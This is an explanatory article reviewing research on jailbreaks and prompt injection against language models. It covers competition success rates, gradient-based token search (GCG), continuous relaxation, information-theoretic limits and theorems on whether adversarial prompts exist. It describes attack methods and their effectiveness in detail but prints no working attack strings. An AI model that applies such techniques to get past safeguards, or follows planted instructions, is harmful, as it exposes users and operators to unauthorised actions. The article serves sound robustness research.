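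After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648, or about 3.2 per cent, succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents with tools were the most vulnerable, at 4.8 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for agents that operated a screen and 2.5 per cent for those that worked on code.

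Counting scenarios instead of attempts gives a much less reassuring result. Leaving out four trial scenarios, participants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13, or 35 per cent. If each of the roughly 12,000 attempts on Opus had had the same 0.5 per cent chance, and participants had spread them evenly, they would have beaten it in about 80 per cent of scenarios:

$$1 - 0.995^{324} \approx 0.80$$

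The actual share was less than half that, so the successes were concentrated in some scenarios. Those scenarios may have been easier to attack, or participants may have spent more time on them. Either way, the average of 0.5 per cent is a poor guide to the risk in any particular scenario.

The competition gave attackers far more help than the sender of an email would have. Participants saw the conversation, knew which action to trigger, watched the agent respond and could revise their text before submitting it. They made about four attempts per submission. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks.

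However, the success rates were lower because attacks also had to stay hidden from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but nearly half of those counted as failures because its reply revealed the attack. An attacker who needs only one payment to go through may not care whether the user finds out a minute later.

The models also date from 2025, and results like these soon go out of date. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Employees of several companies whose models were tested, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, helped write the paper. But the organisers hid the models' names from participants, which makes it less likely that reputation influenced which models they attacked.

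The reruns also suggest that an attacker who cannot observe an assistant may have a reasonable chance of beating it with attacks developed on a well-defended model. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. None of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus.

Planted text may also work better than a direct request. In the 2025 competition, attacks through third-party data succeeded in 27.1 per cent of user sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed into the chat. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the figures were 36.8 and 4.2 per cent. Participants chose their own methods and targets, so this was not a controlled comparison. A session could also include several attempts, so these percentages are not comparable with the 2026 rates,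 which are per attempt.

### Fine-tuning services and downloadable weights

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples the customer uploads. The provider keeps the weights, and the customer queries the retrained model through an API. An attacker can use this service to weaken the model's refusals, much as they could with an open-weight model. But the provider can inspect the examples and test the retrained model, and the change normally affects only the attacker's copy.

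The risk to other people is greater when a business fine-tunes a model on text from outsiders. A company that trains its support chatbot on customers' messages gives every customer a small influence over the model's weights. The six agencies list data poisoning, which is an attack through training data, among the ways to manipulate an agent. A customer who tries it may not see any effect until the next round of training.

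An attacker who downloads a model's weights controls the whole input, including the final tokens that a chatbot application would add. They can try as many prompts as their hardware allows, and no provider can record the attempts or close their account. They can also see the probability of every token in the vocabulary and have the white-box access that gradient attacks require.

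## Why do gradient attacks that fool image classifiers work poorly on text?

An attacker who has a model's weights can compute gradients for a prompt as easily as for an image. A few dozen small steps along the gradient are usually enough to make a classifier mislabel an image. The same method works poorly on prompts, mainly because tokens are discrete. An attacker can make a pixel 3 per cent brighter, but can only change the word "noon" by replacing it with a different token, such as "midnight".

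### The number of possible prompts

Suppose an attacker may add 20 tokens to a prompt and choose each from a vocabulary of 32,000, the size that Meta's Llama 2 uses. The number of possible additions is

$$32{,}000^{20} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{90}.$$

Nobody can test every possible string, so the attacker has to start from one and improve it. The simplest way to do this is to swap a single token at each step. With 20 positions and 32,000 possible tokens, each step has about 640,000 swaps to consider. At an assumed speed of 1,000 prompts a second, testing them all would take almost 11 minutes for each token changed.

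Some changes also help only in combination. Suppose "night owl" would work where "early bird" fails. "Night bird" and "early owl" may be no better than "early bird", so a search that swaps one token at a time may never find "night owl". Testing every pair of swaps would require about 195 billion prompts, which would take six years at the same speed.

The number of possibilities alone cannot explain why text is hard to attack, because images have far more. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and under the usual limit an attacker can set most of them to any of 17 levels, from 8 below the original to 8 above. That allows roughly $17^{3072}$, or $10^{3780}$, altered pictures, far more than the $10^{90}$ for text. The image attack works because the gradient shows how to improve all 3,072 values at once, without testing the alternatives one by one. The number of prompts matters because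 the gradient is a much worse guide to them.

### No small steps

To get a gradient for the choice of a token, researchers write that choice as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this list by the model's table of embeddings gives that token's embedding. The multiplication also works with fractions, so the loss has a gradient with respect to every entry, even though a list with 0.5 in two places doesn't correspond to any text.

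Call the gradient at one position h. Swapping token a for token b lowers a's entry from 1 to 0 and raises b's from 0 to 1. If the loss changed at a constant rate all the way, the effect of the swap would be

$$L(b) - L(a) \approx h_b - h_a = (e_b - e_a)\cdot g,$$

where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the two embeddings and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. One backward calculation gives h for all 20 positions, and so yields all 640,000 estimates at once. At any one position $h_a$ is the same for every candidate, so the attacker can simply look for the lowest $h_b$.

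*Functional Homotopy* (Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2024) proves that this choice is the best possible swap if the loss is linear, meaning that its graph is a straight line. It notes that the standard image attacks are optimal under a similar assumption. The assumption does little harm for images, because the attacker moves each pixel by 2 levels out of 255 and then computes a new gradient. A token swap, however, jumps the whole distance between two embeddings at once.

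This can go badly wrong. Suppose an attacker wants the prompt "The usual train leaves at" to be followed by "midnight", which currently has a loss of 4.6, and can replace only the word "usual". Suppose also that embeddings have two coordinates, x and y, measured from the embedding of "usual", and that moving to (x, y) changes the loss by $-3x + 2x^2 - y^2$. At the starting point, the gradient is −3 for x and 0 for y, so the estimated change in loss is −3x.

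| Replacement | Position (x, y) | Estimated change in loss | Real change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| express | (2, 0) | −6.0 | +2.0 |
| slow | (1, 0) | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| late | (0.5, 0.5) | −1.5 | −1.25 |
| last | (0, 1.6) | 0.0 | −2.56 |

The estimates rank the four words in exactly the wrong order. The top-ranked word, "express", makes "midnight" less likely, while "last", which should be useless according to its estimate, raises the probability of "midnight" from 1 to 13 per cent. The estimate for "express" is also impossible, since it would bring the loss down to −1.4, and a negative log probability can't go below zero. The gradient itself is correct, though. One hundredth of the way towards "express", the estimated change in loss is −0.060 and the real one is −0.0592, but the attacker can't use that point because there is no word there.

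### How wrong the estimates are

Wang and colleagues measured the error on real models using 20 requests from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. For each request, they picked four random positions in the attacker's text, tried every token in the vocabulary at each position, and recorded the loss. This took more than 2.5 million prompts for each model with a 32,000-token vocabulary, and over 10 million for Llama 3, which has a 128,256-token vocabulary. They compared the tokens' true ranking by loss with the ranking from the gradient, using a score that runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists.

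| Model | Gradient ranking | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.517 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.506 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.503 | 0.498 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.507 | 0.50 |

For images, Wang and colleagues report that the same score typically exceeds 0.90. On this evidence, the gradient is almost worthless for text.

Their own attack results, however, suggest that the gradient's ranking of tokens contains some information. They compared two searches that both swap tokens and keep the best result. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) draws its candidates from the tokens that the gradient ranks highest, and the other search draws them at random. After 500 rounds on Llama 2, GCG had succeeded on 53.5 per cent of the requests and random search on 28 per cent. On Llama 3 the figures were 44.5 and 33.5 per cent.

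The explanation may lie in how the score weights the list. It is meant to give extra weight to the top, but a random score of 0.50 implies that it weighted the whole list almost evenly. If it depended mainly on the top few hundred places, two random orderings of 32,000 tokens would share almost nothing there and score close to 0. An attacker only needs a shortlist with somewhat more good swaps than a random one, so the order of the rest of the list doesn't matter. Over hundreds of rounds, even a slight advantage can add up.

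Computing gradients also takes time. A round of GCG took 85 per cent longer than a round of random search, so 500 rounds of GCG took about as long as 900 of random search. Wang and colleagues suggest that random search may therefore do better within a fixed time. Their results support this only for Llama 3, where random search reached 47 per cent after 1,000 rounds. On Llama 2 it reached 37.5 per cent, well below GCG's result after 500. The gradient is thus sometimes worth computing for text, but it is a much weaker guide than in image attacks.

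*Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the same error as a problem of transferring an attack from one model to another. An attacker who computes a one-hot gradient is in effect attacking a second model, which has the same weights as the real one but accepts any mixture of tokens. The attack must then transfer to the real model, which accepts only text. Image attackers face a similar problem when they build an attack on a substitute classifier, and they have found ways to adjust the substitute's gradient so that more attacks transfer.

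Li and colleagues borrowed one of these adjustments. Each layer of a language model passes part of the signal straight through, puts another part through a calculation, and adds the two together. The gradient splits the same way. In most layers of Llama 2 7B, its two parts pointed in partly opposite directions, so they tended to cancel. Halving the part from the calculation raised the share of attacks that produced the exact target text from 54 to 72 per cent, on 100 requests. Adding a second adjustment raised it to 87 per cent.

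Li and colleagues changed only how they computed the gradient, so the original gradient must have been leaving many good swaps out of the shortlist, although none of this measures the gradient's error directly. An attacker can make up for a poor shortlist by testing more candidates, but the search takes longer. Ordinary GCG produced the exact target for 54 per cent of requests when it tested 20 candidates per round, and for 60 per cent when it tested its default of 512, but the time per prompt rose from 3 minutes to 85.

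### Rounding back to real words

Another way to attack text is continuous relaxation, in which the attacker adjusts the embeddings directly, as if they were pixels, and converts the result to tokens once the loss is low. The search goes smoothly because small steps are possible again. However, much of the attack's effect can disappear in the conversion, a drop known as the projection gap.

If the search works with mixtures of tokens, the best mixture for one position might be 40 per cent "last", 35 per cent "late" and 25 per cent "night". The model can process the blended embedding, but no one can type it, so the attacker keeps "last" and discards the other 60 per cent. The same happens at the other 19 positions, although the search had tuned each mixture to work with the blends around it.

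*Prompt Waywardness* shows that the text nearest to an embedding may reveal little about what the embedding does. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) studied continuous prompts rather than attacks. A continuous prompt is a sequence of embeddings optimised to make a model perform a task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. To read such a prompt as text, they replaced each embedding with the token whose embedding had the highest dot product with it. The dot product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results.

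They then tried to make the text misleading. They chose 62 pieces of text that had nothing to do with the task, some of them instructions for other tasks and the rest random sentences. For each, they searched for a continuous prompt that did the task well while staying close to the embeddings of the unrelated text. In symbols, they minimised

$$\text{task loss} + \gamma \times \text{distance from the unrelated text},$$

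with γ set to 0.01 in the main experiments. The model was GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters.

| Task | Accuracy with no constraint | Accuracy when the prompt reads as unrelated text | Overlap with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, 5 classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
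| Type of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

An overlap of 94 per cent usually means that a single word differs. A continuous prompt could therefore classify film reviews about as well as the best available prompt, even though its nearest tokens spelled out, almost word for word, instructions for a different task. The prompt worked because of the small offsets between its vectors and those tokens, and rounding removes the offsets.

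Khashabi and colleagues found the effect to be stronger in larger models and longer prompts. With only four tokens, they could rarely get both good accuracy and a close match to the chosen text. They also deliberately searched for misleading prompts, so their results show that such prompts exist near almost any text. An attacker who doesn't constrain the search this way might find a prompt that survives rounding better, but the loss won't favor such prompts unless the attacker adds a term for it.

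Researchers still use relaxation. In *GhostPrompt*, Zeng, Ye and colleagues (2026) optimise a table of probabilities over the whole vocabulary for each position, then keep the most probable token in each. They chose this method because they consider searching over discrete text "inherently difficult", both because of the number of combinations and because the choice of a token has no usable gradient. They add that local swaps can get stuck on poor solutions.

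### Harm has no formula

Even with a perfect search method, a jailbreaker would have no loss function that exactly matches the goal of getting a useful answer to a forbidden request. In an image attack, the loss does match the goal, because an attacker who wants the label "dog" can minimize the loss for "dog".

A program that scores finished answers would only partly solve the problem. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker would have to generate the answer token by token before scoring it, then run the backward calculation through each of those steps. For a 200-token answer, a single gradient requires going back through the model 200 times.

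Attackers usually optimise the prompt to produce only the opening of the answer. For the railway chatbot, the target might be "My best guess is". The attacker places these words after the prompt, runs the model once and adds up the loss on each word. Carlini and colleagues found that a model that begins with harmful text tends to continue with it, so the attacker does not have to control the rest.

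The stand-in can still favour the wrong prompt. Suppose prompt A makes the chatbot guess 12 per cent of the time, including 10 per cent with the exact words "My best guess is". Prompt B makes it guess 60 per cent of the time, but only 2 per cent with those exact words. B is five times as likely to get the passenger a guess, but the search keeps A because its loss is lower (2.3, against 3.9 for B).

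A model can also produce the opening without the answer. Carlini and colleagues checked a sample of their successful attacks by hand and found a few in which Vicuna, an open chatbot model, produced the toxic word and then took it back as a joke. Wang and colleagues retrained models to give agreeable openings, but a retrained model could produce the opening with nothing useful after it. Their automatic judge rejected such responses.

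Li and colleagues' best attack made Llama 2 7B produce the exact opening for 87 of 100 requests, but a judge counted only 68 answers as harmful. So in at least 19 cases, the search produced the opening its loss targeted, but the attack still failed.

The chat format also makes attacks harder, because the application writes the last tokens before the reply, and earlier attacks on plain language models had often relied on controlling those tokens. Carlini and colleagues tested the effect of position by placing the attacker's tokens either before or after the user's question. Against LLaMA, which had not been trained to avoid harmful output, one attack succeeded in 2 per cent of cases with the tokens before the question and 61 per cent with them after it. Against GPT-2 the difference was smaller, at 67 and 84 per cent.

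### Counting the attacker's bits

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) offers a simpler explanation, that text is hard to attack mainly because each token holds so little information. The smallest model it uses from Pythia, a family of open research models, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Choosing one of them takes $\log_2 50{,}000$, or about 15.6, bits. Inside the model, the same token becomes an embedding of 512 numbers with 16 bits each, for a total of 8,192 bits. (The paper mistakenly prints an exponent of 2,048 here.) An attacker who can write embeddings directly controls about 525 times as many bits per position as one who can only choose tokens.

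Fort's hypothesis is that an attack needs a certain number of input bits, χ, for every bit of output it controls. If the attacker controls the embeddings at a positions, the longest output they can dictate should be

$$t_{\max} = \kappa a, \qquad \kappa = \frac{d\,p}{\chi \log_2 V},$$

where d is the number of coordinates in an embedding, p the bits in each coordinate and V the size of the vocabulary. The attack multiplier κ is the number of output tokens that one position controls.

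To measure κ, Fort picked random tokens for both the context and the target. He used gradients to adjust the first few embeddings for up to 300 steps, with no limit on the size of the change. An attack succeeded if the model produced the target exactly, and he recorded the target length at which half the attempts succeeded. Across eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, κ ranged from 24 to 128. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, changing the embedding of one token was enough to make the model output more than 100 random target tokens.

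For the smallest Pythia, with 70 million parameters, he also ran an attack that could only replace tokens. It went through the attacker's positions in order, tried every token in the vocabulary at each, and kept the best. It used no gradients, so the poor estimates described above cannot explain its weakness.

| Pythia, 70 million parameters | Replacing tokens | Changing embeddings |
|---|---|---|
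| Bits per position | 15.6 | 8,192 |
| Output tokens controlled per position (κ) | 0.12 | 24.2 |
| Input bits per output bit (χ) | 8.3 | 21.7 |

The token attack needed about eight input tokens to force one output token, while a single embedding forced 24 output tokens. The embedding attack was therefore about 200 times as strong per position. The bit count predicts a factor of 525, and Fort considers this a good match for such a simple theory. Tokens were more efficient per bit, which he attributes to the model having been trained on tokens and never on arbitrary vectors.

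Part of this gap would remain even with a perfect search. An attacker who controls $a$ tokens can write at most $V^a$ different inputs, and so can produce at most $V^a$ different outputs. There are $V^t$ possible targets of length $t$, so an attacker cannot force arbitrary targets longer than their own text. This means κ cannot exceed 1 for tokens, while embeddings reached 24 on the same model. But 0.12 is still far below 1, and a single greedy pass is a crude search. The experiment does not show how much of the shortfall comes from the search and how much from the model.

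The same arithmetic helps to explain why image classifiers are such easy targets. Within the limit of 8 levels, a CIFAR-10 attacker has about 12,600 bits with which to control one choice among ten labels, or 3.3 bits. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 give a text attacker 299 bits, and an arbitrary four-token opening takes up 60 of them. The first attacker has thousands of input bits for each output bit and the second has five. (An agreeable opening is far likelier than random tokens to begin with, so it should need less control than this suggests.)

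Fort's law fits the results less neatly than the summary suggests. He stresses that χ stays between about 15 and 25 across the Pythia family, but it was 49 for Microsoft's Phi-1. The largest Pythia model also had a smaller κ than the next largest, although the theory predicts a larger κ for its wider embeddings. All the models were small, and the attacks targeted random tokens rather than answers the models had learned to refuse. The comparison between tokens and embeddings used only the smallest Pythia model.

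### Text and images against the same kind of model

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison by attacking chatbots through both text and pictures. In each case, they took harmless conversations and tried to make the model's next reply contain a chosen toxic phrase. For text, they could add up to 30 tokens and used the two best automated attacks they knew of: ARCA, which swaps real tokens, and GBDA, which works with mixtures of tokens and converts them to real tokens at the end.

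| Model and input | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, text | ARCA | 84% |
| GPT-2, text | GBDA | 16% |
| LLaMA, text | ARCA | 61% |
| LLaMA, text | GBDA | 10% |
| Vicuna, text | ARCA | 8% |
| Vicuna, text | GBDA | 1% |
| Mini GPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter, images | Gradient steps on pixels | 100% |

The text figures are for tokens placed after the question, the better position for the attacker. GBDA did far worse than ARCA throughout. This is consistent with converting mixtures back to tokens destroying much of their effect, but the two attacks also differ in other ways.

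The image attack, a standard one from computer vision, started from a random picture and took at most 500 gradient steps on the pixels. It succeeded every time on all the models tested, whatever the conversation was about. Mini GPT-4 gives the clearest comparison with text, because its makers connected an image network to Vicuna without changing Vicuna's weights. Much the same language model therefore resisted at least 92 per cent of the text attacks but none of the image attacks.

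Both attacks also targeted the opening of the reply, and in both the application wrote the tokens just before it. The lack of a formula for harm and the chat format therefore cannot explain the difference in results. They make any attack harder, but an attacker with a good gradient overcame them. The remaining explanation is that tokens differ from pixels, which fits both the poor gradient estimates and Fort's count of bits.

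The comparison was uneven, though, because the image attack had far more freedom. Thirty tokens hold about 450 bits, whereas an ordinary picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 1.2 million, and Carlini and colleagues put no practical limit on how far the pixels could change. The image attack made only small changes, which suggests that it did not need all that freedom, but nobody gave the text attack a comparable amount.

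The 8 per cent figure also reflects the limits of the attacks used in early 2023. A year later, Wang and colleagues obtained harmful answers from a newer version of Vicuna for 99.5 per cent of their requests, both with GCG and by swapping tokens at random. The two percentages measure different things, because Wang and colleagues asked for harmful answers rather than one particular phrase. Still, when random swaps work that well on a close relative of the model, the low figure from 2023 can hardly mean that Vicuna was safe. Carlini and colleagues suspected this at the time, and later tested their attacks on cases where they knew a working prompt existed.

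## Are adversarial prompts rare, or only hard to find?

An attack on a language model can fail because no prompt within the attacker's limits would work, or because the search missed one that does. The attacker sees the same failure in both cases, but in the second the model is safe only until someone searches better.

After their text attacks on Vicuna mostly failed, Carlini and colleagues wanted to know whether adversarial prompts were rare or only hard to find. They built tests in which they already knew that a working prompt existed, so any failure had to come from the search.

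### Tests with a known answer

They started with short pieces of text from Wikipedia. GPT-2 almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama", for example, whatever comes earlier. An unusual opening can change this. After "The first name [Barack", it is likely to close the bracket instead.

To build a test, Carlini and colleagues put a million random strings in front of such a piece of text and recorded the token GPT-2 produced each time. They chose the rarest of these tokens as the target, so about one random string in a million would produce it. Because they had already seen a string produce the target, they knew that each test had at least one solution. They might never have found a string that produced a target picked in advance.

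The attack then had to find a string, not necessarily the same one, that produced the same token. The attacker controlled 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, depending on the test. Carlini and colleagues ran the two attacks they had used on Vicuna, and also let the attacks use longer strings than the known solution.

| Tokens the attack could use | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
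| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

A perfect search would score 100 per cent in every row. Even with ten times as many tokens, the better attack failed more than two thirds of the tests. The failures against Vicuna are therefore poor evidence that Vicuna had no adversarial prompts.

The GPT-2 results do not show that aligned models have adversarial prompts, because GPT-2 was not trained to refuse requests and the targets were ordinary tokens. Carlini and colleagues could only conjecture that a better text attack would make aligned models produce harmful output. They reasoned that current attacks miss solutions that exist, and that altered pictures can already make such models misbehave. The picture attacks are only indirect evidence about text, because a picture can produce embeddings that no text can.

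### One string in a million

If a share q of all strings works and an attacker draws n of them at random, the chance that at least one works is $1-(1-q)^n$. For one string in a million and a million draws, this gives

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.63.$$

Three million draws raise the chance to 95 per cent, while 10,000 draws give a chance of only about 1 per cent. ARCA's 11.1 per cent could therefore be much better than guesswork if it tried far fewer than a million strings per test.

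Adversarial prompts can be rare and still very numerous. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are 2.5 billion strings of two tokens. If one in a million of them works, there are 2,500 adversarial prompts of that length. At the same rate, there would be about $10^{88}$ among strings of 20 tokens.

Random guessing is practical on a small model because each guess takes little computation. The computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so a model with 7 billion weights needs about 56 times as much as the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million. If a computer can test 1,000 strings a second on the smallest GPT-2, it can test a million in about 17 minutes, but the same test would take about 16 hours on the larger model. Carlini and colleagues had to repeat the process for many pieces of text, and they say they used only GPT-2 because of the computation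 this required.

Random search can take much longer when working strings are rarer. If only one string in a billion works, finding one takes a billion draws on average, which is 12 days on the small model and nearly two years on the larger one. Nobody knows in advance what fraction of strings will get a forbidden answer from an aligned model. A researcher who draws a billion strings without success can conclude only that working strings are probably rarer than about one in 300 million.

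### Steering a model to a chosen word

A guided search can find strings that random sampling would almost certainly miss. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) used such searches in *What's the Magic Word?* to study how far a short prompt can steer a model. They borrowed the idea of a reachable output from control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and cruise control. An output is reachable if some input steers the system to it.

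Researchers took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for a prompt of up to 10 tokens that, placed before the passage, would make a chosen token the model's most likely next token. For prompts of one to three tokens, they built the prompt from last token to first, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. If that failed, they ran GCG with 4, 6, 8 and then 10 tokens.

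| Target token | Model | Cases | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real next token in the article | Falcon-7b | 5,000 | 97.2% |
| The real next token in the article | Llama-7b | 5,000 | 98.6% |
| The real next token in the article | Falcon-40b | 500 | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 likeliest tokens | Falcon-7b | 1,875 | 89.4% |
| One of the model's 75 likeliest tokens | Llama-7b | 1,875 | 85.5% |
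| One of the model's 75 likeliest tokens | Falcon-40b | 750 | 85.7% |
| Any token, chosen at random | Falcon-7b | 616 | 46.4% |

The figures above 97 per cent are the least informative about attacks, because language models learn to predict the real next token and often need little help to produce it. The random targets are closer to an attacker's task, and the search still reached almost half of them.

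A token's original rank hardly predicted how long a prompt was needed to make it the most likely next token. Prompts of four tokens or fewer were enough for some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary. A developer therefore can't assume that an output is hard to trigger just because the model almost never produces it.

We cannot tell from the experiment whether prompts exist for the other 54 per cent of random targets. Each GCG run tested about 26,000 strings, but a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens (the figure Bhargava and colleagues give for Falcon) allows about $10^{48}$ strings of ten tokens. The researchers therefore treat their results as lower bounds.

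### What a proof can settle

When there are too many prompts to test, only a proof can show that none of them works. Bhargava and colleagues proved a condition under which no prompt works for self-attention, the part of a language model that passes information between tokens. The text the attacker can't change pulls a self-attention layer's output away from the target, and each of the attacker's k tokens can push it back by at most a limited amount γ. If the pull is greater than kγ, no prompt of k tokens can reach the target. A real model has many such layers with other calculations between them, and extending the proof to the whole model is an open problem.

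Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved something that points the other way. In models built like GPT-3, every output has some input that produces it, for all but a vanishingly small set of possible weights. The reason lies in how the layers work. A layer rescales its input x to a standard size, written LN(x), runs a calculation f on it and adds the result to the original x. Because of the rescaling, the calculation can never add more than some fixed amount M. To get a chosen output y, an attacker needs an x for which

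$$x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

If x lies within a distance M of y, so does the right-hand side. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function from a ball to itself maps at least one point to itself, and that point is the x the attacker needs.

However, x can be any vector, so the proof applies to attackers who can write embeddings directly and doesn't guarantee that a text with the same effect exists. Jiang and Haghtalab also stress that an input can exist even if no one can find it in a reasonable time.

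### A theorem about text

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a result about prompts made of text. They score each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good, and write the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

$P_-$ is the badly behaved part, $P_+$ is the well-behaved part and α is the weight of the bad part before anyone enters a prompt. The theorem has two further assumptions. First, the average score of $P_-$ must stay at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. Second, the two parts must remain distinguishable. For each new sentence in a passage written by $P_-$, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under $P_-$ to its probability under $P_+$ must on average exceed β, however long the passage already is.

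Under these conditions, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any small ε the attacker chooses. The number of sentences it needs is at most about

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right).$$

The proof works by changing the weights of the mixture. Suppose the railway chatbot's output is a mixture of cautious text, which never guesses a departure time, and reckless text, which always does. The reckless part has a weight of one in a million, and β is 5. Each sentence the attacker writes that is typical of reckless text multiplies the odds in favour of the reckless part by $e^5$, or about 148. Its weight is 2 per cent after two sentences, 77 per cent after three and 99.8 per cent after four, so the model's next sentence will almost certainly be reckless.

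Wolf and colleagues complete the proof by showing that such a prompt must exist. The average log ratio over all n-sentence passages that $P_-$ might write is more than βn, so at least one passage must have a log ratio of more than βn. The attacker can use that passage as the prompt.

Making bad behaviour rarer does not help much in this model. If α were a thousand times smaller, the attacker in the chatbot example would need only about 1.4 more sentences. Wolf and colleagues also consider a developer who generates n answers and keeps the best-behaved one. This adds ln n / β to the length of the prompt the attacker needs, which is less than one sentence for 100 answers. An operator's system prompt helps more, since the length the attacker needs grows in proportion to the system prompt's length.

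According to the paper's summary, the result covers any behaviour with a finite probability, within the limits of the framework. Those limits are important because they exclude some behaviours. For example, a chatbot might guess a departure time in one answer out of a thousand, whatever anyone writes to it. The behaviour has a non-zero probability, but no prompt can make it more likely. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because this chatbot's output can't be split into two parts that meet the theorem's conditions. Experiments are needed to find out whether a real chatbot meets them.

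Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on the chat version of Llama 2 13B. No one can extract $P_-$ from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to express a bad trait, such as being disagreeable, and used that copy as a substitute. They then prompted the original model with passages the copy had written. The original began to behave like the copy after roughly three sentences, close to their estimate from the theory. Adding Llama's default system prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

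This is decent evidence that the mechanism works for personality traits in one model, but weaker evidence about dangerous requests, which the experiment did not include. The theorem also covers only the model's next sentence, whereas useful instructions may run to several paragraphs. Someone who has already trained a badly behaved copy also has little reason to attack the original, unless the original can do something the copy can't.

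Another theorem in the paper shows that if the log ratio does not vary too much, most sufficiently long passages drawn from $P_-$ will work as adversarial prompts. With the values that Wolf and colleagues estimated for disagreeableness, at least 90 per cent of such passages should work once they are five sentences long. The same passages would make up a negligible share of random strings of tokens, so how rare adversarial prompts are depends on whether one draws passages from $P_-$ or tokens at random.

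### What a forced word is worth

Forcing a model to output a chosen token doesn't mean an attacker can get a useful answer from it. A passenger who forces the railway chatbot to output "midnight" learns nothing about the train. A useful answer may take hundreds of tokens, and the attacker usually can't specify them in advance because they don't know the answer. Bhargava and colleagues tested only single tokens and left longer outputs to later work.

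A user can also get many outputs without searching for a prompt. A chatbot asked to repeat "The last train leaves at midnight" probably will. Bhargava and colleagues rule out inputs that write the target into the text themselves, but their definition of a reachable output still allows requests to repeat something. If such requests count, a prompt trivially exists for almost any harmless sentence. It makes sense to exclude them for jailbreaks, since the user gets back only what they typed. In a prompt injection, however, repetition can be all the attacker wants, such as getting an assistant to repeat a false departure time to an honest passenger or pass a planted command to a tool.

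Another weakness of the early experiments is that they used models without safety training, namely GPT-2 and the plain text predictors that Bhargava and colleagues studied. Refusal training might remove some adversarial prompts altogether, but Wolf and colleagues conjecture that it also makes the remaining bad behaviour easier to trigger. In their tests on two traits, β was about five times as large for the chat model as for the same model before alignment, and a larger β means a shorter prompt is enough to trigger the behaviour.

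### Models with safety training

More recent work has looked for adversarial prompts in models that do refuse. Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, asked whether strings with no readable request could still produce harmful answers. They used 50 targets from AdvBench, each the opening of a harmful reply. Every search began with 100 exclamation marks and went through the positions in turn, trying five random tokens at each and keeping the best one if it made the target more likely. The search used no gradients and tested up to 100,000 strings per target.

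| Model | Targets on which the search succeeded | Average number of strings tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 52% | 49,182 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 62% | 33,536 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 38,229 |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 18,272 |

If the judge was right, adversarial strings exist for at least half of the targets on each of these models, and a very simple search can find them. With 100 positions to change, the search usually found a single swap that helped, which kept it from getting stuck as it would in the "night owl" example, where two words help only in combination. But we cannot infer from this what share of all strings works, because the search builds each string from the last instead of drawing from the whole set. For the targets it missed, including almost half of those on Gemma, the original question remains open.

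The success rates may be somewhat too high. Another language model judged the answers produced throughout each search, and Rando and Vaiter counted the best one. With up to 20,000 rounds per target, even a judge that is rarely wrong has many chances to score a failure as a success. The strings also look nothing like ordinary text, and all four models gave them extremely low probabilities, so a filter could probably detect them.

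Adversarial prompts are easier to find when the attacker keeps the request readable. Rando and Vaiter cite earlier work in which a similar random search, helped by a carefully written prompt, succeeded on every target with far fewer attempts. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write prompts that produce a chosen behaviour. The prompts were varied and readable, and they worked for every request in a subset of AdvBench. Adversarial prompts are therefore not always gibberish, and a search that starts from plausible language may find them sooner.

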